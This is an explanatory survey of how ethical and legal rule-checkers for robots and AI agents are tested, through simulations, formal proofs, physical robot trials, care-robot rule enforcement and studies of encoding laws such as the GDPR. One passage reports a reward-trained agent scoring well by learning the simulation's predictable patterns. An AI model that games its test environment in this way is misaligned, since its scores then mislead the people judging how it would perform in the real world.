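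In 1,000 test runs, the robot delivered the package every time. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the robot carried out a rescue each time. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, matching the 44 runs in which it detected a conflict between its obligations. The robot therefore appears to have pushed people only when its priorities required it. A few hand-built scenarios could have shown the order of those priorities, but they would have been much weaker evidence that the robot pushed nobody at other times.

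The more revealing results came when Dargasz changed the world slightly. In one version, there are two bridges and a person stands permanently on the left one. The robot learned to use the right bridge. Dargasz then moved the person to the right bridge, with these results over 1,000 runs each:

| Robot and world | Deliveries | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the person on the left bridge, always starting from the same corner | 1,000 | 0 |
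| The same robot with the person on the right bridge | 1,000 | 438 |
| After retraining the guard network only | 586 | 0 |
| After retraining the delivery network as well | 1,000 | 0 |

The robot's norms were the same throughout, and it detected no conflicts in any of the tests on the right bridge. The guard network had never learned that crossing there could push someone off. Retraining only the guard stopped the robot from pushing people, but the robot kept trying to use the bridge that the guard had closed, and some runs ended with it wandering into the river. In another pair of worlds, Dargasz moved the place where people fell in from the shore to a bridge. Rescues dropped from 536 of the 537 runs with someone in the water to 99 of 396, because the robot kept heading for the old spot. Testing the reasoning unit alone would not have revealed any of these failures.

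An agent can also score highly in a simulation by learning how the simulation works. Dargasz compared the robot with an agent that had no explicit reasoning and learned from a single combined reward for deliveries, rescues and avoiding pushes. That agent pushed nobody and made a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone was in the water. It had learned that it could wait for a person to clear the bridge and still reach the swimmer in time. It had also learned where the person on the shore would fall in, and waited there. Real accidents are not this predictable, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would rescue anyone outside the simulation.

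Some outcomes depend on numbers that the researcher picks. Dargasz started the reason-based robot in the dilemma 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge and a 10% chance at each step that the swimmer would drown. The robot saved the swimmer 761 times and pushed the other person 456 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it saved only 413 swimmers. Dargasz argues that the robot's reasoning was equally sound in both cases, because the moral judge didn't know the probabilities, and that counting rescues is the wrong way to assess it. That may be right, but people deciding whether to use the robot would still need to know how many swimmers it would save, which they could learn only from data from real rivers.

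Dargasz offers the bridge world as a possible starting point for a shared benchmark but writes that substantial work remains before it comes anywhere close to real conditions. The simulated people follow a small set of fixed rules, so they are much more predictable than real ones. The robot has only two obligations and no other robots to coordinate with. Everyone it meets has the same moral status, and there are no animals. The simulator also supplies the morally relevant facts, such as whether someone is in the water, which a real robot would have to work out from its sensors.

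### Choosing which scenarios to run

A simulation with many adjustable settings has too many combinations to test them all, and detailed runs can be slow and expensive. Random sampling may waste most of the budget on uninformative cases. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the next scenario based on the results so far.

The method needs a system whose behaviour stays fixed during testing, a range of scenarios and a list of measurable outcomes, such as cost or fire damage. It also needs a stakeholder, someone who can say which of two sets of outcomes better fits an ethical criterion. In the main experiments, Parashar and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o in place of a person and gave it the criterion in writing.

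SEED-SET builds two *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that make predictions for untested cases and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The first, *g*, predicts the outcomes *y* of a scenario *x*. The second, *h*, uses the stakeholder's earlier pairwise choices to predict how strongly they would favour those outcomes. Splitting the problem helps because a scenario may have dozens of settings but only three or four outcomes that the stakeholder cares about.

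The method then runs the pair of scenarios with the highest value of

V(*x*) = I(*g*; *y*) + E[ I(*h*; *z*) + *h*(*y*) ]

Here *z* is the stakeholder's judgement, I measures how much a new result should reduce a model's uncertainty, and E is the average over the outcomes that the first model expects. The first term favours scenarios whose outcomes are hard to predict. The second favours outcomes that would reveal more about the stakeholder's preferences, and the third favours outcomes that the stakeholder is likely to rank highly. The third term concentrates the search on cases that matter to the stakeholder, while the first two help prevent it from settling too early on one familiar kind of case.

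Parashar and colleagues tested SEED-SET on three applications:

- **Power grids.** Each scenario placed small energy sources on a standard model grid of 5 or 30 connection points. GPT-4o had to favour service to rural and underserved areas first and low cost second.
- **Fire rescue.** A simulated drone searched a semi-urban area and decided whether to spray fire retardant. The scenarios had 30 settings, of which only nine mattered. GPT-4o had to favour cases with high chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading, so the search went looking for trouble.
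- **Traffic routing.** This was an additional case study on designing routes through a city.

In the reported experiments, SEED-SET found up to twice as many optimal test cases as the methods it was compared with and covered large scenario spaces 1.25 times as well. Its advantage was clearest with many settings. A single model linking scenarios directly to preferences also beat random sampling on the small grid, but it failed on the larger one.

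These are gains in search efficiency. To score each method, Parashar and colleagues wrote a formula that approximated the instructions they had given GPT-4o. For the grids, the formula was the score for priority areas minus half the cost. A separate ranking based on GPT-4o's own choices gave roughly the same results. The results therefore show that SEED-SET finds scenarios that fit the criterion it is given, but not that real residents would accept that criterion. The grid scenarios are also closer to design proposals than to tests of an agent's conduct, because each one is a plan for where to put the energy sources.

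The fire-rescue use is more promising for a compliance architecture. The job company could use SEED-SET to search for networks and permissions under which its agent sends the most data abroad, and it would probably find problems sooner than with random testing. The share of violations among those cases would not be the agent's overall violation rate, because the method deliberately seeks out bad cases. Parashar and colleagues also assume that the list of outcomes is complete. If nobody listed remote access from abroad as an outcome, the search would not target it.

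### Proving that an agent chooses correctly

Even a well-chosen sample leaves some scenarios untested. Model checking covers every state of its model, and researchers have applied it to ethical choices. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) covers agents that may have to decide whether to obey a rule. Its example is ETHAN, an aircraft agent that knows the Rules of the Air but may break them to save lives. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies agent verification to a robot's ethical governor, a component that assesses the robot's options and removes the less ethical ones.

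The proof about ETHAN concerns only how it chooses between plans. It covers the states of the program, including the agent's beliefs and the plans it is considering, under every combination of sensor inputs that the researchers have listed, however unlikely. It therefore covers rare emergencies as thoroughly as routine flights.

To conclude that the aircraft itself will behave ethically, one has to assume that the agent's beliefs are true, that the list of inputs includes everything relevant, and that each plan has the effects its designers expect.

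Collenette and colleagues describe a similar argument for RoTRA, though they did not carry out the proof. A model checker could show that a car never ignores a "must". They write that if the encoded rules are also correct, the car is guaranteed to follow the rules of the road. But this guarantee also requires the car's beliefs to be true.

Suppose a car is approaching a traffic light. Its encoded rule is that if it believes the light is red, it must stop at the white line. The car obeys every "must" and otherwise drives on. Leaving aside its other duties, it can be in three states:

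| What the car believes | What the rule requires | What the car chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The light is red | Must stop | Stops |
| The light is green | Nothing | Drives on |
| Nothing about the colour | Nothing | Drives on |

Using the notation from the first section, where □ means "at all future moments" and **B** marks a belief, the property to prove for a car approaching a light is

□ (**B** red → stop)

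The model checker goes through all three states and finds no violation, so the proof holds. The car believes the light is red only in the first state, and it stops there.

Suppose the light is red, but low sun shines into the camera and the software classifies the light as green. The rule doesn't apply because the car doesn't believe the light is red. The car drives through the red light, and its behaviour still matches the proof. Collenette and colleagues suggest that RoTRA could also run inside a monitor that records when a car departs from its advice. If that monitor took its facts from the same camera, it would not record a violation.

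The law requires □ (red → stop), which is about the light itself. To get there from the proof, one needs a second premise:

□ (red → **B** red)

This premise is that whenever the light is red, the car believes it is red. Analysing the car's decisions cannot establish this, because the car's belief depends on cameras, weather, dirt and passing lorries. Even if both premises hold, "stop" means only that the car chooses to stop, and it may still slide over the line on an icy road.

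Trying to prove a stronger property is still worthwhile, because it can expose a real fault. An engineer might require the car to stop unless it believes the light is green. The model checker would find a violation in the third state, where the car has no belief about the colour and drives on. The engineer could then add a rule for that state and run the check again. A test team might need a long time to come across a junction where the camera reported nothing. But the repaired car would still drive through the red light in low sun, because it would believe the light was green.

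### What only contact with the world can test

Running more scenarios helps most when the researchers have made the relevant features of the simulation adjustable. The bridge world exposed the faulty guard network because Dargasz could move a person from one bridge to the other. It could not have shown what the robot does when someone on the bridge waves it back, since the simulated people can't wave. People may also change their behaviour once they know how the agent behaves. Pedestrians who learn that a car always brakes for them may step out more often, and a simulation based on their earlier habits would then be out of date.

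A proof can reduce the physical testing a system needs. Once engineers have proved that a self-driving car's software commands a stop whenever it classifies a light as red, they don't need to drive through thousands of junctions to check that decision again. They can instead test how often the car recognises a red light and whether it then stops before the line. Even with the proof, a car that misses one red light in 1,000 and has no other safeguard will run about one in 1,000.

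Engineers can add camera errors to a simulation, but they need to test cameras on real roads to find out how common the errors are and when they occur together. Low sun, for example, could cause errors at every junction along a road on the same evening.

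## What changes when the checker runs on a physical robot?

In a simulation, robots start exactly where the program puts them and move exactly as commanded, unless researchers add errors on purpose. Physical robots start slightly out of place, drift off course and receive messages late. Few researchers have tested ethical checkers under these conditions. Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots when they wrote *Machine Ethics*, an overview of the field.

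### Keeping robots out of a hole

One of the five, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One robot, A, had to cross a 220 by 180 cm arena to reach a goal. Another, H, stood in for a person and headed straight for a virtual square hole 60 cm wide. The software gave A the hole's location, but H could not detect it.

A's ethical checker was a simulator, which the researchers called a consequence engine. Twice a second, it went through these steps:

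1. It took the current positions and headings of the robots.
2. For each of about 30 places where A could go next, it simulated ten seconds of movement by A and H.
3. It scored how dangerous each outcome would be for each robot.
4. If H was equally safe whatever A did, it chose an action that was safe for A. Otherwise, it chose the action that was least dangerous for H.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Suppose a person is about to walk into a hole. If the robot stands still, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it moves into the person's path, they collide at low speed and both score 4. Under the rule, the robot moves into the person's path, because 4 is the lowest score available for the person.

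When A was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When H was also there, A left its route, drove towards H and set off H's collision avoidance, which turned H away from the hole. This also worked every time, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs for either trial. The trial with H showed that a robot can sometimes compromise its own safety to protect another, as Winfield and colleagues say in their abstract.

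They then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved both robots three times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account of the work, attributes the 14 failures to dithering. A had time to save one robot, but the videos showed it starting towards one, detecting the danger to the other, changing course and reaching neither in time.

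The consequence engine chose again every half second, with no record of its last choice. When two robots were in nearly equal danger, a small change in position could reverse that choice, so A may have followed its rule at every step and still saved neither. A proof that covered each decision separately, like the one for the car at the traffic light, would not have revealed this fault, which only appears over a series of decisions.

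The small differences between runs also explain why A often succeeded. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at the same moment, so A sometimes detected one danger first and dealt with it before the other appeared. In a simulation without random errors, all 33 runs would have ended the same way. The 58% success rate depends on how precisely the researchers could line up three robots in that arena, so it doesn't predict how often A would save someone elsewhere.

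Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between the two robots because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to decide which robot A should save, but the 14 failures could have been avoided without settling that question. Picking a robot at random and sticking with the choice would have been better than saving neither.

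The physical runs also tested the engine's assumption that H would keep moving in a straight line. H did so only roughly, but the engine updated its prediction so often that the error shrank as A got closer, and A still reached H reliably.

Much of the experiment remained artificial. An external tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and A used its own infrared sensors only to avoid collisions. The consequence engine ran on a laptop because the simulator needed more computing power than the robot had. Its model of the arena was fixed in advance, so A could not have responded if someone had moved the hole.

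### Humanoids that follow Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, extended the idea to two NAO robots, humanoids that can walk and talk. They describe most robot controllers as having three layers. The top layer sets a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle layer breaks the goal into tasks, such as opening a door, and the bottom layer turns the tasks into movements, such as raising an arm. They added a fourth, the Ethical Layer, which simulates the robot's options and can override its current goal.

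Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer with Asimov's three laws. A robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The researchers used these laws because they give a clear order of priorities to test. They didn't claim that these are the right laws for robots.

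The arena contained two small tables, A and B, and the researchers labelled one of them dangerous. One robot had the Ethical Layer, and the other stood in for a human. About once a second, the layer considered sending its robot to either table or to one of three points on the stand-in's predicted path. It calculated how safe each robot would be at the end of each option:

safety = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*d* − 0.25)</sup>)

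Here *d* is the predicted final distance from the dangerous table in metres. The value is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the stand-in's safety was 0.75 or less, meaning a predicted final distance of about 36 cm or less, the layer used only that value. Above that threshold, it used its own robot's safety and whether the robot would be obeying an order, giving more weight to the order.

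Vanderelst and Winfield ran the same code in four experiments:

| Situation | What the ethical robot did | Priority tested |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal is the dangerous table, and it has no orders | Went to the safe table | Protecting itself when nothing else is at stake |
| The stand-in orders it to go to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table | Obedience before its own safety |
| The stand-in walks towards the dangerous table | Blocked the stand-in, then went to its own goal | Human safety before its own safety |
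| The same, but the stand-in has ordered it to go to the other table | Blocked the stand-in, then carried out the order | Human safety before obedience |

The paper shows the robots' paths in five trials of each experiment, and the ethical robot behaved as intended. An earlier version, Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), includes a control in which the stand-in walked to a safe table. The ethical robot carried out its order without stepping in, so it was not simply blocking anyone who moved.

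Running on physical robots tested several things that a purely simulated agent could have skipped. The ethical robot had to recognise a spoken order, walk to the right place and arrive in time. Because the robot's calculations were noisy, the layer changed its course only if the best option beat the next best by at least 0.2, which prevented needless switching. A similar margin might have reduced the e-puck's dithering.

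However, the ethical robot's model of the "human" was unusually accurate because the researchers had programmed the stand-in to behave as the model predicted. The stand-in looked at its destination, walked there in a straight line and stopped within half a metre of another robot. A real person might look at a phone while walking, or step around the robot.

The speeds also made a rescue easier, because the stand-in walked at no more than 3 cm per second and the ethical robot at up to 8 cm per second. The layer's checks were one second apart, and a person can easily walk a metre in that time.

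According to Vanderelst and Winfield, moving the layer from the laboratory to real use requires rules that depend on the outcomes of actions, and sufficiently good predictions of those outcomes. Their example is a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. The robot should accept a refusal only if the medicine's expected benefit and the harm of skipping it are both below a set threshold. They suggest that a health worker or a database could supply these two values.

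That would make the robot easier to build, but it would leave the hardest predictions to someone else. People may also disagree about the right answer. *Machine Ethics* describes a test in which five ethicists judged the decisions of another system, GenEth, across several areas of care. Their agreement with the system ranged from 75% to 100%, and the most disputed area was whether to accept a patient's treatment decision or try to change the patient's mind.

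### Enforcing rules on a care robot

A more recent system has norms designed for a specific job. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. The robot shows patients their exercises, delivers meals and calls a nurse when necessary. The paper's software, SLEEC@run.time, performs *runtime enforcement*, meaning it monitors a running system and changes the system's behaviour when it would otherwise break a norm.

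SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule has a default obligation followed by exceptions. One of the robot's rules for training sessions works like this:

- **If** the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- **unless** the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage them,
- **unless** the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask them on its screen how they want to continue,
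- **unless** the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

A later exception overrides an earlier one, but only if all the earlier conditions also hold. If C<sub>0</sub> is the condition of the default rule and C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> and so on are the exceptions, the obligation attached to C<sub>*i*</sub> applies when

C<sub>0</sub> ∧ C<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ C<sub>*i*</sub> ∧ ¬C<sub>*i*+1</sub>

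where ∧ means "and" and ¬, as before, means "not". For the last exception, there is no further condition to rule out.

A patient who completes every repetition and then has pain from the exercises never meets the condition for the training rule's first exception, so under the rule the robot should show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order of exceptions so that the robot would not interrupt sessions unnecessarily. They write that the robot's basic programming, rather than its SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems.

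The software enforces the rules in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions. For example, it counts a room as too warm at 26°C or above.
2. An enforcer applies the rules to those conditions and works out the robot's obligations.
3. An executor translates the obligations into tasks.
4. The robot's own software carries out the tasks, which take priority over anything it had already planned.

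Unlike the data-transfer agent's legal checker, this enforcer can order a new action, such as calling a nurse. The centre could also replace the rules without stopping the robot.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for the robot. Only one is labelled legal, and it forbids the robot from sharing a patient's data without the patient's consent or with anyone not authorized to see it. The others cover things like privacy during training, requests for snacks and waking a patient for a meal.

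To validate the rules, two of the researchers interviewed four academic experts, chosen partly for convenience. The interviews led to changes in the rules. One expert helped add a rule for patients who complain of being tired, and another suggested splitting a rule to better respect patients' choices. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold data when a patient has not consented. Two thought this protected the patient's autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted the third expert's view.

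The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, with some adjustments. All four worked in areas related to computer science and had published research on SLEEC methods, so they were well placed to spot an ambiguous exception. But nurses would know better how patients react when a robot wakes them, and a lawyer could judge whether the data rule is adequate.

### What the 750 cases tested

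In the main experiment, a program gave random values to the conditions in the rules for 750 cases. A test program on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, sent these values over Wi-Fi to the enforcement software on a separate computer and recorded the obligation it returned. The robot received the expected obligation in all 750 cases.

De Sanctis and colleagues simulated the TurtleBot's perception because readings from its own sensors could have interfered with the conditions they wanted to test. They also wanted a robot with limited computing power, to see whether the software would still respond quickly. The test program also replaced the motors, so the experiment used the robot's computer and network connection but didn't require it to act physically.

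The expected answers came from the test conditions and the same definition of a SLEEC rule that the enforcer follows. The 750 matches are therefore good evidence that the programmers translated the rules correctly into software. They can't show that the rules are good, as one of the mealtime rules demonstrates:

- **If** the patient is not ready to eat, remind them,
- **unless** they are asleep, in which case wake them gently,
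- **unless** they are in REM sleep, in which case let them sleep and inform a nurse,
- **unless** they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert a nurse.

Under the published definition, the last exception applies only to a patient in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake, not ready to eat and at risk of hypoglycaemia gets only a reminder. If that combination came up in the test, the expected answer would also have been a reminder, and the software would have passed. More random cases of the same kind would not expose the problem, though a nurse reading the expected answers might notice it at once.

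The results on speed are easier to interpret. On average, an obligation reached the robot 76.1 milliseconds after the test program changed a condition, and the slowest took 104 milliseconds. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, and most of the delay came from the software around them. De Sanctis and colleagues also tried 110 artificial sets of rules and found that the running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for sets about the size of the largest published one they considered.

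A delay of a tenth of a second is unlikely to matter when a robot is reminding someone to eat. But the measurement leaves out the time a real robot would need to recognise that a patient is in pain and to act, as well as any delay before a nurse arrives.

De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the software on ARI, a humanoid robot. They tested one representative rule, for training sessions, and ARI responded correctly, displaying an exercise in one situation and asking how the user wanted to continue in another. This shows that the enforcer can control a humanoid robot through its existing software. But the ARI version didn't yet support time limits, so it couldn't fully carry out even the rule's default obligation, which includes waiting for a minute.

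In the experiments, SLEEC@run.time selected the obligation that its rules specified and delivered it quickly when given correct conditions, and one of those rules also worked on a humanoid. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that SLEEC@run.time effectively ensures that the system adheres to ethical principles. The 750 cases did not test the robot's sensors, its movements or the quality of the rules, all of which affect how often it would do the right thing for a patient.

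### Asking older people to judge a robot

Another way to test a rule is to ask people whether the resulting behaviour is appropriate. Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti (2017), in *An intervening ethical governor for a robot mediator in patient-caregiver relationship*, did this with a humanoid robot for people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can reduce patients' control of their facial muscles, leaving their faces blank whatever they feel. Caregivers may then misunderstand them, which can harm their relationship.

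The robot monitors a conversation between a patient and a caregiver and steps in if someone breaks a rule about acceptable behaviour. According to *Machine Ethics*, it could detect how loudly the patient was speaking, whether the patient had stood up to leave and whether the caregiver had asked the patient to take medicine. The researchers tested it in four scenarios, called "yelling", "quiet", "stay-in-the-room" and "safety-first". In "safety-first", the robot might warn the caregiver that the patient had reacted badly to the medicine before.

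*Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's web page about the project, describes the evaluation. The researchers recorded the robot's interventions and showed the videos to people aged 60 or older, whom they considered the target population. In formal interviews, they asked the participants about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate. They used the answers to evaluate the robot and find ways to improve its rules and behaviour.

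This kind of evaluation can catch mistakes that the 750 cases could not, because the participants' judgement doesn't depend on the rule that produced the behaviour. For example, a robot might correctly measure that a patient is speaking loudly and correctly apply its rule against yelling. A participant could still object that the patient is hard of hearing, not angry.

However, an intervention that looks helpful on video may embarrass a patient when it happens in front of their caregiver. People over 60 also don't necessarily have experience of Parkinson's disease or of caring for someone who has it. To find out whether the robot improves relationships, researchers would have to follow patients and caregivers who use it.

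### What was real in each experiment

The four projects made different parts of the test real:

| Project | Body | Sensors | People | Stakes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues | Wheeled robots moving around an arena | Infrared sensors for avoiding collisions; external tracking for positions | Robots stood in for people | A virtual hole | Short runs, including 33 with two robots in danger |
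| Vanderelst and Winfield | Humanoids walking and talking | Speech recognition; external tracking for positions | A robot stood in for a person | A table labelled dangerous | Short trials, with five shown per experiment |
| De Sanctis and colleagues | A wheeled robot's computer; a humanoid for one rule | Mocked in the 750 cases | Four experts assessed the rules | Imaginary patients | 750 separate cases and a short demonstration |
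| Shim and colleagues | A humanoid that spoke and gestured | Loudness, standing up and requests to take medicine | People aged 60 or older judged videos | Simulated conflicts | Four types of scene |

*Machine Ethics* counted five demonstrations, including those with the e-pucks, the NAO robots and the mediator, and judged all of them far from practical use. De Sanctis and colleagues' system is newer and has more detailed norms, but it has less contact with the physical world than the e-pucks had in 2014.

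A physical body made the biggest difference where the norm depended on movement and timing. The e-puck's dithering mattered because the other robots kept moving while it changed course. The care robot's rule about sharing data would depend much less on walking and turning than on recognising who is asking. A test of that rule could use a stationary robot, as long as it had to identify real people by their faces or voices.

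None of these experiments tested whether a robot could tell that a real person was in danger. *Machine Ethics* describes this as difficult even in a controlled environment, because the risk depends on the person and the context. The same fall is more dangerous for someone frail, and a nearby nurse may already be dealing with it. The imagined care robot would get much of this information from a smartwatch that tracks the patient's heart rate, activity and glucose. If the watch missed a drop in glucose, the robot would fail the same way as the car that mistook a red light for green.

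The experiments were also too short to show whether people adapt to a robot, as pedestrians might to a car that always brakes for them. Two of the e-puck runs that Winfield and colleagues illustrate lasted about 15 and 21 seconds. A patient who trained with the same robot every day for weeks might start to ignore its encouragement, or discover that reporting pain ends the session early.

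## Do the encoded rules say what the law requires?

The care robot's software returned the expected obligation in all 750 test cases, even though one of its rules could leave a patient with low blood sugar waiting for help. An agent that correctly follows a faulty rule can likewise break the law.

The Australian government did this on a large scale with a welfare system nicknamed robodebt. The system spread people's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although their benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and claim benefits. The system would count them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and calculate that they had been overpaid. The sums were correct, but the law required a different calculation. The government raised hundreds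 of thousands of wrong debts, which led to a class action and a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

### Why the law is hard to encode

Some legal terms are *open-textured*, meaning that their wording doesn't settle every case. In the US, people who go bankrupt can usually have a student loan cancelled only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". According to *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik et al., 2024), most federal appeals courts require debtors to prove three things, including that they couldn't maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits instead use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. The same debtor could therefore win in one part of the country and lose in another, so a checker would need to know which court would hear the case.

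Exceptions cause a different kind of error. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, present a method for turning legal text into rules in Deontic Defeasible Logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which one rule can defeat another. A simplified rule about data transfers and its exception might look like this:

*r*: the destination country lacks approval ⇒ the transfer is forbidden

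*s*: the user has given informed, explicit consent ⇒ the transfer is permitted

*s* > *r*

The last line gives the exception priority over the general rule. If a programmer leaves it out, the two rules conflict and the logic reaches no conclusion. If the programmer reverses it, the exception never takes effect. Both mistakes are easy to miss in testing, because both rules apply only when a user has consented to a transfer to an unapproved country.

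An encoding can also become wrong after it is finished. On 16 July 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that had allowed companies to send personal data to certified firms in the US. From that day, a checker that still accepted the Privacy Shield was wrong, although nobody had amended the GDPR.

Programmers can't always ask a court what a provision means before they encode it. Australian courts, for example, can only hear a matter that involves an immediate right, duty or liability. Whether a newspaper gave "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work it quoted also depends on the facts, so no rule written beforehand can settle every case.

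### One data transfer, two verdicts

The 2023 data-transfer agent shows how far a short rule can be from a regulation. Hayashi and colleagues print part of the legal checker's code, in which a transfer is legal if:

- the data are personal,
- the GDPR applies in the country the data are leaving, and
- the user has consented to a transfer for that purpose.

The rule mentions the destination country but doesn't check it. The paper's flowchart does check the destination, so a fuller version of the program may too, and Hayashi and colleagues describe their use case as simplified. But the checker accepted plans that used the server outside the EU, and the paper doesn't say which country that server is in or why it would meet the GDPR's conditions.

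The GDPR's own rules on transfers are in Articles 44 to 49:

| Article | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 44 | Every transfer to a country outside the regulation's territory must meet the conditions in these articles and the rest of the GDPR. This includes onward transfers from that country. |
| 45 | The European Commission can approve a country whose data protection is adequate. Transfers there then need no specific authorisation. |
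| 46 | Without that approval, a company can use safeguards such as standard contract clauses, if users have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. |
| 47 | Groups of companies can use binding corporate rules as a safeguard, under conditions that this article sets out. |
| 48 | A foreign court's order to hand over data counts only if it rests on an international agreement, unless another ground for the transfer applies. |
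| 49 | A few exceptions allow transfers without approval or safeguards. One is explicit consent from a user whom the company has told about the risks. |

Consent to the transfer is therefore one exception among several in the GDPR, but the printed rule makes it a requirement for every transfer.

Suppose the server outside the EU is in a country that the Commission has not approved, and the company has no contract clauses or other safeguards. When signing up, the user ticked a box agreeing to transfers of their data for job recommendations. The company didn't mention any risks. The agent now plans to send the user's data to that server.

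Under the encoded rule, the data are personal, they are leaving an EU country, and the user has agreed to a transfer for this purpose, so the transfer is legal. Under the GDPR, Article 45 doesn't permit the transfer because the destination country lacks approval, and Articles 46 and 47 don't permit it because there are no safeguards. The consent exception in Article 49 doesn't apply either, because the company never told the user about the risks of sending data to a country without approval or safeguards. The transfer is therefore unlawful unless another exception applies.

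The rule can also be too strict. In 2019, the Commission approved transfers to businesses in Japan. If the company needs to process a user's data to provide a service the user signed up for, it may have a lawful basis for doing so without asking for consent. Article 45 could then allow it to send the data to a server run by a business in Japan, but the encoded rule would block the transfer because the user never agreed to it.

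A third difference is in how the rules handle data that have already left the EU. Article 44 explicitly covers onward transfers of such data. Under the printed rule, however, whether the GDPR applies depends on the country the data are leaving, and the checker treats anything outside the GDPR's scope as legal. A second transfer, from one foreign server to another, might therefore pass without consent. The agent's database also labels each dataset as GDPR data or not, which could prevent this if the full program uses the label.

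A closer encoding would have this form, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

lawful transfer = other GDPR duties met ∧ (approved country ∨ adequate safeguards ∨ valid exception)

The published database couldn't support this rule because it records what the user has agreed to, but not what the company told them first. Informed and uninformed consent would look the same in any hand-built scenario that used only the database's fields, so no such scenario could reveal the consent error. To find it, someone would have to compare the database with the regulation before running any tests.

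### How much do people differ when they encode the same law?

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia each encoded parts of the country's Copyright Act. In the first week, they worked alone on four exceptions that let people use protected works for purposes such as research, parody and reporting the news. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, then worked separately on provisions about what copyright covers and what infringes it. Each had up to 7.5 hours a week.

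A program compared their files in pairs. It divided the number of terms or rules that two people shared by the average number in their files. The table shows the average similarity, both before and after the research team tidied differences in things like naming and verb tense:

| | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
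| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures don't measure how often the three disagreed about the law, because rules can be written differently and still always give the same answer. For example, one person might write "if A or B, then C", while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The increase in the second week is also weak evidence that the meeting helped, because there were only three people and they encoded different provisions each week.

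Some of the differences did affect the meaning. The Act has an exception for "research or study", which one participant encoded as one term and another as two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the second version was closer to the case law. Another provision lists matters that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether a use is fair. One of the three participants encoded these as ordinary facts instead of obligations.

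Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) note in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that people long treated coding the law as literal translation, an approach that researchers now question. The copyright exercise supports those doubts, since three people with similar training interpreted the same text differently.

Escher and colleagues looked more directly at mistakes. They recruited 19 computer scientists (advanced students or recent graduates) and six law students with professional legal experience. The participants formed 15 teams, nine with only computer scientists and six that paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that would tell people whether part of the US Bankruptcy Code applied to their debts.

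The extract covered three kinds of debt that bankruptcy usually doesn't cancel: debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. The law treats each debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan needs advice about both. Escher and colleagues tested the tools with imaginary borrowers who had several debts. Only two of the 15 tools had the right structure, one from each type of team. Some stopped as soon as a user reported child support, before reaching any question about student loans. Others implied that people could escape a debt from fraud by enrolling in school.

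These errors occurred in the part of the law that legal experts consider clear. The teams also had trouble with "undue hardship". Six of the nine computer science teams asked users whether repayment would cause it, and two borrowed a definition from disability law. The ninth left the exception out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

All the law students recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, but five of the six mixed teams made the courts' tests stricter so they would be easier to code. Many replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled loans for people above it. The sixth team's tool told users to consult a lawyer.

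The study suggests that putting a lawyer on the team isn't enough. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student learned how the program worked, and the partners kept checking each other's understanding. The study can't rule out that lawyers help, because six mixed teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the participants were students working for a few hours.

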